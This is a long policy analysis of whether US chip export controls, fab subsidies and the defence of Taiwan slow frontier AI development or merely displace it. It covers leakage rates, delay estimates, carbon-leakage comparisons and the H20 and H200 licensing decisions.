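# Export controls, chip subsidies and the defence of Taiwan: do they slow frontier AI or move it elsewhere?

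## What are the three measures, and what were they meant to do?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. It depends on AI chips, which very few companies can make. Data centres use thousands of these chips to train AI models and run them for users. Governments try to influence the supply in three ways: they restrict exports of the chips and the tools that make them, subsidise chip factories at home, and prepare to defend Taiwan, where most of the best chips come from. Each measure affects how much computing power exists and who holds it, so each could change the pace of AI development, whether or not it was meant to.

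### One chip, from design to data centre

Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs and sells the chip but owns no factory that could make it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's products account for over 60% of the world's AI compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI systems), and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Gizmodo and others give a figure of about 90%, but it covers only graphics processors, the type Nvidia sells, and leaves out the custom chips that Google and Amazon design. Since the leading designers are American, the United States can block sales at this step. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, decides which chips need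 a licence and which buyers get one.

A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's design onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch firm ASML makes the world's only EUV machines, according to Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026). Each is roughly the size of a bus and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Washington Examiner's *Semiconductor supplier ASML continues to dominate, but for how long?* The Netherlands can stop a sale by refusing an export licence, and the United States can press it to do so. PolicyRisk's *ASML Holding*, a company profile rather than an official record, says EUV sales to China have been blocked since 2019 because of an American demand. China can currently neither make nor obtain these machines, Euronext (2026)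 reported.

Nvidia sends its designs to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which produces them in a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. TSMC had 72.5% of the world contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung of South Korea had 5.9% and SMIC of China had 5.4%. Those figures combine AI processors with phone chips and simple power controllers. TSMC has a larger share of advanced production, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* puts the vast majority of world capacity for the 3- and 5-nanometre generations there. TSMC does have rivals at the newest generation, as Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market before it did, in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Taiwan's government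 can refuse exports at this step, and so can the United States, because American rules cover some chips that foreign factories produce. China could stop shipments with a blockade or an invasion.

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor and delivers data fast enough to keep it busy. Three firms make HBM. SK Hynix held 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Because the two Korean firms supply about five-sixths of HBM, the South Korean government has the most direct power to withhold it, though the US government has already restricted what Korean firms may sell to China.

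TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin silicon layer with short, dense wiring. This packaging method is called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), and Epoch AI says TSMC essentially controls the capacity for it. A processor made in another country may still have to go through TSMC's packaging lines before it can be used for AI.

It matters which of these steps is scarce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a shortage of packaging from late 2024 to early 2025, followed by a shortage of memory that Epoch expects to last through 2027. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS and HBM by value, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. If a government had removed some processor wafers from the market that year, the designers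 could probably have outbid phone makers for the rest and built as many AI chips as before. Removing memory would have reduced the number of AI chips they could build. Epoch expects wafers to become scarcer too over the next few years, as Nvidia and others move to the 3-nanometre process.

The finished chip goes to a data centre, usually one owned by an American company. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The world's total stock was roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This unit compares chips by their peak speed on paper, so a Google chip that can perform 2.3 times as many 8-bit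 operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents, although its speed in practice may differ. The host government can influence this last step through land, permits and electricity, and the United States can still influence it through export licences.

### Why compute matters

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) sorts AI developers' chips by whether they are used for research, training or inference. Training sets a model's internal parameters by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through it. Inference means running the finished model to answer users' requests, and it takes more compute when the model reasons at length before it replies. In research, developers find better methods by trying many of them, mostly on smaller models, and a laboratory short of chips can try fewer. A shortage can therefore hurt even a developer that has enough chips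 for one big training run.

Better methods also reduce the need for chips. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 80,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years. A country with few chips can therefore reach today's frontier later, but by then the frontier has usually moved, and advancing it has taken ever more compute. The gap can be short. The Chinese firm DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two performed about equally well. CNAS notes that DeepSeek is widely believed to have drawn on OpenAI's know-how.

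CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, concludes that controlling compute is one of the best ways a government can influence the technology. Chips are easier to control than ideas because they are physical objects with a narrow supply chain, while ideas spread through conversations and the outputs of other people's models.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. On the present trend, a measure that halved the world's output of new compute would set that output back nine months but not stop its growth. Few of the measures that governments have tried come anywhere near halving it.

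### The measures and their official purposes

Export controls deny a buyer chips or the means of making them. The United States restricted some chipmaking equipment for China as early as 2019, but its broad rules date from 7 October 2022. They added advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to the list of controlled goods. They also required licences for items bound for supercomputers in China and for fabs there that made sufficiently advanced chips, which for processors meant the 16- and 14-nanometre generations or later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would by default refuse licences for Chinese-owned fabs and would decide case by case for multinationals' fabs in China. The rules also covered certain chips made outside the United States and required Americans to get a licence to support work at these advanced fabs.

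Officials explained the rules in the press release announcing them, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They argued that China used such chips to build advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to plan and decide faster in war, and to monitor its own citizens. One official, Thea Rozman Kendler, said China sought to lead the world in AI by 2030. Six days later, BIS linked the rules to a wider goal that Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had set out in September. He wanted the United States to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

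Washington tightened the chip controls in each of the next three years. In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with a framework that capped chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration rescinded it, but CNAS still saw the rule as a signal that the United States was willing to control who gets AI compute anywhere.

The American CHIPS Act of 2022 pays companies to build chip factories, or fabs, in the United States. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*, a compliance notice on the October 2022 export controls, gives the act's aim as restoring and advancing American leadership in semiconductor research, development and manufacturing. China subsidises fabs too, and CNAS puts the spending through one state fund at close to $100 billion. Unlike export controls, subsidies don't stop anyone from buying chips. A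 subsidised fab can raise world output if it adds to existing fabs, but if it replaces one in Taiwan, it works more like insurance against losing Taiwan's supply.

Preparations to defend Taiwan protect the existing supply of chips, and so the pace of AI development, by making an attack less likely to happen or succeed. Their legal basis in the United States is the Taiwan Relations Act, which Congress passed in 1979, eight years before TSMC was founded. The act provides for defensive arms and treats any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force or embargo as a threat to peace in the western Pacific. Chips became part of the argument later, through the idea of a "silicon shield", which holds that the world depends so heavily on Taiwanese chips that China would hesitate to attack and other countries would hurry to help.

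### Holding China back, and slowing everyone

None of these American statements names slower AI development worldwide as a goal, and the policy around them mostly favours faster development. A government can extend its country's lead by slowing its rival or by speeding up development at home, and Washington has tried both. CNAS also recommends both, asking the government to keep frontier AI training in the United States and its closest allies and to deny China the compute that would bring it a military or strategic advantage.

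The private motives of those involved might have differed from the official ones. Some of the people who prepared the 2022 controls knew the arguments about AI catastrophe well. Jason Matheny, for example, had researched existential risk at Oxford, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But Transformer reports that the resulting strategy was to stop China from being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do most of what people can. The Trump administration then shifted towards spreading American technology as widely as possible. David Sacks, its AI adviser at the time, argued that it was better to have Chinese AI running on American chips than to give China a reason to build its own. The two administrations disagreed about whether to sell chips to China, but by Transformer's account neither asked American developers to slow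 down. The article openly criticises the idea of an AI race, so its author had good reason to report any hidden aim of slowing AI. This evidence is only about Washington, and allied governments that joined the controls may have had aims of their own.

People easily confuse three aims. The first is to hold China back, which is a form of differential slowing (slowing some developers more than others). The second is to secure the supply of chips against war or blackmail, which tends to keep AI development going if it succeeds. The third is to slow the frontier itself, which requires the leading developers, most of them American, to advance more slowly than they otherwise would.

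The memory market shows how the first can happen without the last. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers, while Chinese firms were reportedly stockpiling. New American controls then closed that market, and by the second half of 2025 the four big American designers were using nearly all of the world's supply. Epoch AI attributes this both to the loss of Chinese demand and to the designers' own rapid growth, so the controls explain only part of it, but the memory that China could no longer buy was still used elsewhere.

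People who want frontier AI itself to slow mostly think it is advancing faster than the ability to manage it. Developers and researchers warn that people could misuse very capable systems or lose control of them, and more time would allow more safety research, more testing and better law. Matt Sheehan and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Transformer, say that AI itself is winning the race between the United States and China, and that "we're nowhere near ready for what it will bring." Someone worried about the Chinese military would call a control a success if it moved a dangerous project from Shanghai to Texas. For someone worried about the pace of AI, the same move may have achieved nothing, or may even have made things worse by giving the faster developer more chips.

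The displacement objection holds that when chips are taken away from one developer, the work usually reappears in another place, under another owner or by another method. If a rule keeps 100,000 AI chips out of China, but the factory still makes them and American firms buy them all, China has 100,000 fewer chips and the world total is unchanged. If smugglers then get 30,000 of them into China, its loss falls to 70,000. Some smuggling does occur, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. China's loss also shrinks over time if its engineers learn to do more with fewer chips or its fabs learn to make their own. The strong form of the objection is that everything removed comes back somewhere. The weaker form, that much of it does, is easier to believe, and it allows that a measure could still slow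 AI by whatever amount doesn't return.

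## How can slowing be told apart from moving?

The displacement objection is a claim about quantities, so testing it means comparing the amount of compute with and without a policy measure. The count depends on where AI development happens, which can be in several countries at once. A Chinese company with researchers in Hangzhou might train a model in a Malaysian data centre run by an American firm, on chips that TSMC made in Taiwan. An export rule can change one of those locations without changing the others.

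### Four meanings of "where"

Chip manufacturing is the slowest to change location, because a new fab takes years to build. Subsidies and the defence of Taiwan mainly affect where chips are made.

Companies usually install the chips in a different country from the one where they are made. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The Carnegie Endowment similarly estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025.

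Control is harder to locate, since a chip can have an owner, an operator and a tenant. Most frontier developers use chips they don't own, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI also reported that in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its rival xAI. The deal transferred use of the compute from one frontier developer to another without moving any chips.

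A state can claim authority over a data centre because it stands on the state's territory or because one of the state's companies runs it, so governments' claims can overlap. A project that moves abroad may therefore still be subject to American law if an American company runs it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among those with reported AI uses. These figures are rough because the collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, investment stands in for compute, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. They also warn that a legal claim doesn't guarantee control, which depends on enforcement and on the company's cooperation.

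Finally, AI systems can be located by where their researchers work. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* assigns each system to the location of its authors' main organisation. It would still count a Chinese laboratory's new models in China if the laboratory began training them in Malaysia, but would count them in Singapore if the laboratory moved its offices there, even if it kept the same chips.

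### Five channels of displacement

Restricted work can resume in five ways, and they don't all defeat the same aim of the restriction. The table uses a ban on selling AI chips to one country as an example.

| Channel | What happens | Restores the restricted country's compute? | Restores the world's compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The denied chips still arrive, for instance through smugglers | Yes | Yes |
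| Relocation | The same developer computes abroad | Yes, at a distance | Yes |
| Substitution | The developer uses other chips, or methods that need fewer | Yes | Yes |
| Entry | New countries build capacity | Only if its developers can rent there | Yes |
| Reallocation | Other developers buy the denied chips | No | Yes |

Someone who only wants to hold one country back can ignore reallocation, but slowing the whole frontier requires considering all five channels.

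*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on restricting access to AI models, reports several of them: in the short term, developers smuggle chips, buy uncontrolled ones or rent cloud computing, and later they look for ways to use larger numbers of weaker chips. Entry is harder to attribute to a ban. The Carnegie Endowment notes that Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract AI developers, but they might have done so without export controls, and only capacity that the controls caused counts as displacement.

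Closing one channel can push work into another. After American rules tightened the definition of a controlled AI chip in October 2023, widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Counting only legal sales would have overstated the effect of those rules. Adding up the channels carelessly would understate it, because the same chip could be counted both as smuggled into China and as bought by an American firm.

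Reallocation can protect the frontier even when the world's total compute falls. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and other uses, and a rich laboratory can outbid those users when chips run short. This protection may be temporary. In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow their own a third faster than the total. They would hold about 80% within five years, leaving few other users to outbid.

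### The leakage rate

Let c be the share of compute that a measure would remove if nobody responded to it. The leakage rate, L, is the fraction of that removed compute which comes back through any of the channels. What remains is the net cut:

net cut = c × (1 − L)

If a measure removes 50% of compute and 60% of that leaks back, the net cut is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

The leakage rate, L, depends on whose compute is being measured. In the earlier example of 100,000 denied chips, 30,000 of them smuggled in, L is 30% for China but 100% for the world, because American firms buy the rest. Both figures are correct, and two people who cite different ones may only have different aims.

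The rate can also go above 100%, if a ban provokes a country into building more capacity than it lost, or below zero, if others copy the ban and cut back too. Nobody observes L directly, because it depends on how much compute there would have been without the measure. Export controls could be working well even if Chinese compute grows every year, because it might have grown faster without them.

### From a cut to a delay

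When compute grows quickly, even a large cut costs little time. Suppose it multiplies by g each year. A lasting net cut of half leaves developers with half of what they would have had at every date, so they reach any given level late, by the time compute takes to double. In general:

delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − net cut)) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so g = 5 is a reasonable starting point. The cuts and leakage rates below are illustrative and don't describe any real policy.

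| Illustrative measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| 50% cut, no leakage | About 5 months |
| 50% cut, 60% leakage | Under 2 months |
| 90% cut, no leakage | About 17 months |
| Growth falls from 5x to 3x a year, until compute has risen 125-fold | About 17 months |

In the last row, growth itself slows, so the delay lengthens for as long as the slower growth lasts, whereas a single cut causes a fixed delay of 5 months. At fivefold growth a year, compute increases 125-fold in three years. At threefold growth, the same increase takes 4.4 years, a delay of about 1.4 years. The delay is 11 months for a 25-fold increase and 22 months for a 625-fold one.

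*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) has a similar result for what AI systems can do. It rates each system by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes in half of its attempts. Halving every system's horizon would delay one-month horizons by only 0.6 years, while doubling the time that horizons take to double would delay them by 4.8 years. This favours measures that keep output growing more slowly for years over ones that remove a single batch of chips, if the goal is a long delay.

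The choice of g matters less than the leakage rate, at least within the range of current estimates. Epoch AI's 90% interval for g is fourfold to sixfold, so a 50% cut would cause a delay of between about 4.6 and 6 months. But growth may soon slow without any policy. Epoch AI found that longer training runs have supplied around a third of the increase. Runs of more than about nine months stop making economic sense, and developers may reach that limit around 2027. If training compute grew no faster than the world's output of new compute, the delay from a 50% cut would be nine months.

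### What the formula leaves out

The formula estimates when developers will reach a given amount of compute, not when AI will gain a given ability. Its main omission is algorithmic progress, meaning new methods that get more from each chip. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that better algorithms multiply the effect of a given amount of training compute by about 3.5 each year. If that continued regardless of the chip supply, effective compute would grow 5 × 3.5, or 17.5-fold, a year. The 50% cut would then delay progress by about 3 months rather than 5. With the fall from fivefold to threefold growth, three years' worth of progress would take about 8 months longer, rather than 17.

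But a chip shortage also slows the search for better algorithms, and Whitfill and colleagues build this into their model. They write the speed of algorithmic progress as

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the efficiency of the algorithms, E is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With steadily growing compute, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Slower compute growth then slows the algorithms in the same proportion, and three years' worth of progress again takes 4.4 years. Under these assumptions the simple formula's 17 months is about right after all.

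The evidence for the model is modest. The model predicts that, within a family of models sharing the same algorithms, time horizon rises in a straight line with training compute when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after they corrected for how efficiently each model used its training compute. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they don't regard the result as decisive. They also assume that progress is limited by compute rather than by the supply of researchers. If AI systems could do enough of the research to keep improving without more chips, a chip shortage would delay progress much less than the model implies.

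The amount of ability gained from a given amount of compute can also change. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. For models without reasoning training, the rate is 6 points a year. A new training method like this can outweigh months of delay in the chip supply.

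*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that limits on compute still matter as algorithms become more efficient, because developers with more compute will very likely stay ahead even as everyone's abilities grow. That helps a government trying to preserve a lead, but not one trying to keep a particular ability out of everyone's hands, because the compute needed to reach it keeps falling.

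### Evidence from carbon leakage

Economists have long studied a similar problem called carbon leakage. When one country makes polluters pay, some emissions may move abroad instead of disappearing. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed the research on schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade permits. Across 25 modelling studies, leakage rates ran from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. Applied to the illustrative 50% cut in compute, the mean rate would leave a delay of a little over three months, and the maximum rate would leave less than two weeks.

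Studies of carbon-pricing schemes in operation find less leakage through trade than many of the models predict. Chen and colleagues combined three of these studies and found no statistically significant effect on international trade. Eskander and Fankhauser (2021) looked at climate laws more broadly and found no evidence that they had increased international leakage over two decades. This may be partly because the measures were mild, since the European Union gave vulnerable industries generous free permits in the early phases of its scheme. But Chen and colleagues did find a significant shift of investment away from regulated places in Europe and China. For chips, this suggests that trade figures could look reassuring while companies were already planning data centres and fabs elsewhere.

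In the models, each additional tenth of world emissions that a scheme covers lowers the leakage rate by nearly 5 percentage points. Paroussos and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the European Union's efforts. The governments that control separate steps of chip production have a similar reason to act together. But the climate estimates are too uncertain to supply a precise rate for chips. Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, still describe the leakage rate as subject to significant uncertainty.

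The analogy with carbon pricing is imperfect. A carbon price discourages a factory from emitting, whereas a chip export ban removes one customer. If the chipmaker can already sell everything it makes, other customers buy those chips, and global leakage can approach 100% almost at once. New chip production should also appear much more slowly than new cement or steel production, because cement and steel plants can be built in many countries, while only ASML can supply the machines for the most advanced chips.

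Innovation also has opposite effects under carbon prices and chip controls. When a carbon price leads companies to invent cleaner technology, other countries can adopt it and cut their emissions too. If a chip shortage leads developers to invent more efficient training methods, their rivals can use those methods to get more from every chip they own. The two policies also differ in whether relocation matters. Moving emissions achieves nothing, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, but moving chips from one country to another can be the whole purpose of an export control.

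### Does a ban only act as a tax?

David Manheim, who writes on AI policy, argued in 2025 that a ban on chips usually works like a large tax. Chips are a form of capital, and capital goes where it earns the most. A ban makes some routes more expensive, but people will smuggle chips or find another way to use them as long as the profit exceeds the added cost. He compared this to sanctions on Russian oil, which change its price without keeping it off the market.

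Manheim applied the same reasoning to data centres. He argued that a chip with a quarter of the efficiency could still be worth using to run models in places where electricity costs less than a quarter as much. This comparison counts only the power bill, though the operator must also buy more of the weaker chips. Since most users don't care where a data centre is, companies will build wherever the highest-paying customers want them to. He concluded that the country making the chips would gain little from making them, and the countries making the best use of AI would gain most.

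He argued separately that if AI advances very fast, new fabs will open too late to matter, and that if it advances slowly, the technology will spread everywhere before any country can turn a lead in chips into a lasting advantage.

People who had studied chip controls replied first that, unlike oil, which comes from many producers, advanced chips depend on a handful of firms, and much of those firms' skill lies in experience that a new competitor can't buy. Manheim answered that a handful of companies once dominated oil too, and that Chinese investment could weaken the chipmakers' position within about a decade.

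His critics also argued that a control can be useful without being complete. Through 2024 and 2025, Russia continued to sell its oil, but for $15 to $20 a barrel less than the world benchmark price. One critic argued that if the United States kept ten times as much compute as China, it could run ten times as many AI agents, even if both countries had equally good models.

The weak point in the tax argument is that a tax reduces how much people buy as well as raising the price, by an amount that depends on how easily buyers and sellers can adjust. Smugglers can't move data centres' worth of chips as easily as traders redirect tankers, so China may lose a good deal of compute even if smuggling restores some of it. The argument is much stronger for the world as a whole, because other customers can legally buy the chips China is denied.

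One reply argued that the delay before a control affects AI models depends on what is banned. Buying and installing chips takes 6 to 12 months, and developing a model on them takes another 6 to 18, so a ban on chips in 2025 could affect Chinese models by 2027. A ban on chipmaking machines would first have to reduce the output of fabs, so it might not affect models until around 2030. Manheim accepted both dates but pointed out that 2030 is late for anyone who expects the decisive advances before then.

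Besides conceding points about the dates, he agreed that he had treated fast and slow progress too much as a binary. He also agreed that chips aren't interchangeable like barrels of oil, partly because a buyer can't fully check a finished chip for hidden vulnerabilities, and that rented chips are a poorer substitute for owned ones than he had assumed. In the end he thought export controls on chips would probably matter, but he remained doubtful about policies to move chip production and called the overall question unclear.

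## How far have chip controls held back Chinese AI?

After four years of American chip controls, Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, yet their models are only months behind. How much of either gap the controls caused depends partly on which chips they allowed. For long periods, China could legally buy chips nearly as good as the banned ones.

### How a chip control works

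American chip controls set a performance threshold, and companies need a licence from BIS to export chips above it. BIS decides each application by a published standard of review. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the exporter makes an exceptional case. Under case-by-case review, it can approve any sale that meets its conditions. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the standard of review, even if the threshold stays the same.

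The controls reach chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or machines. Since late 2023 they have also included a worldwide licence requirement based on where the buying company has its headquarters, as described in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore faces the same requirement as its parent, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters of this in May.

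Chinese companies could still design their own chips and order them from foreign fabs. Until November 2026 the companies involved could largely screen these orders themselves, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. Such chips now need American approval if they exceed a certain performance level. Samsung and TSMC have reportedly halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they wait for licences.

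BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the chip's top speed by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

BIS counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. If a chip handles several number formats, BIS takes the highest result. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score. BIS now also applies TPP to whole data centres. Its November 2026 rule on rented compute sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

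### Chips designed to fit under the limits

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it had both performance equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Connection speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with the same processing power for AI but with the connection between chips slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese companies could legally buy them for about a year. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

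BIS dropped the connection test in its October 2023 revision, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without that measure, a buyer could have combined many small, efficient chips that each stayed under the TPP limit. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. For somewhat weaker chips, the exporter had to notify BIS before a sale.

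The H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, had a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just outside that lower band. It had only 15% of the H100's processing power but faster memory. This made it weak for training but quite good at running trained models, which depends heavily on memory speed.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Direct sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 5,000 | 600 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
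| A800 | about 5,000 | 400 | Unrestricted until late 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed since October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Unrestricted until late 2023 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | Unrestricted until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The administration relented in July, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue from licensed sales.

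By then the Chinese government had its own objections. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July over alleged backdoors in the H20, and state media called the chip unsafe and outdated, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Beijing also barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200, which has the H100's processing power but larger and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of about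 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on the sales. Shipments to China can't exceed half the quantity that American customers receive, and making the chips can't take up production capacity that those customers need. Chinese buyers must screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Sending the chips through the United States also lets the US government collect a 25% tariff on them.

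This was a large concession on paper. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) calculated that it cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The H200 has about 6.7 times the total processing performance of the H20, which accounts for the whole change. Del Sozzo and colleagues also found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. If that pace continued and the limit stayed fixed, the gap would return to 23.6 times in about four years.

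### How many H200s has China received?

Few of the approved chips have reached mainland China. Companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, according to licence records described in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the approved chips had shipped as of May.

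ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer. By early November several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about that many, while roughly 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, according to unnamed people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Nobody has published a full count, but these reports suggest the mainland has received tens of thousands, a few per cent of the number approved.

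Nvidia's accounts are consistent with this. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October. Even at $20,000 each, 600,000 chips would have brought in $12 billion, so most of the Hong Kong chips were probably still unsold. In November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason.

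Since January, the main obstacle to Chinese purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips has been the Chinese government. Its economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approves each purchase separately. In July, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for running models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Beijing wants to depend less on American technology, and it reportedly worries that the chips could contain hidden vulnerabilities because they pass through the United States on the way to China (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*).

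Regulators have directed buyers to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them. Running 500,000 H200s would take about 625 megawatts before cooling, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Hong Kong's data centres have a total capacity of about 581 megawatts.

While these chips sit in storage, nobody computes with them, so in this case a restriction on China also reduces the world's usable compute. But the 600,000 chips amount to only about 3% of the world's stock of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, and at fivefold growth a year, a 3% cut delays developers by about a week. Nvidia could still sell the chips to customers elsewhere.

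### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress has tried to take some of these decisions away from the president. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, soon after Trump's decision on the H200. The draft required the government to notify Congress of sales to adversaries of any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025).

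The committee approved a revised version in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported. It set two thresholds. Exporters would need a licence for chips above the lower one, which Congress could block by joint resolution, and couldn't sell chips above the higher one to countries of concern. Trump's adviser David Sacks opposed the bill and endorsed a post arguing that it would weaken the president's position against China.

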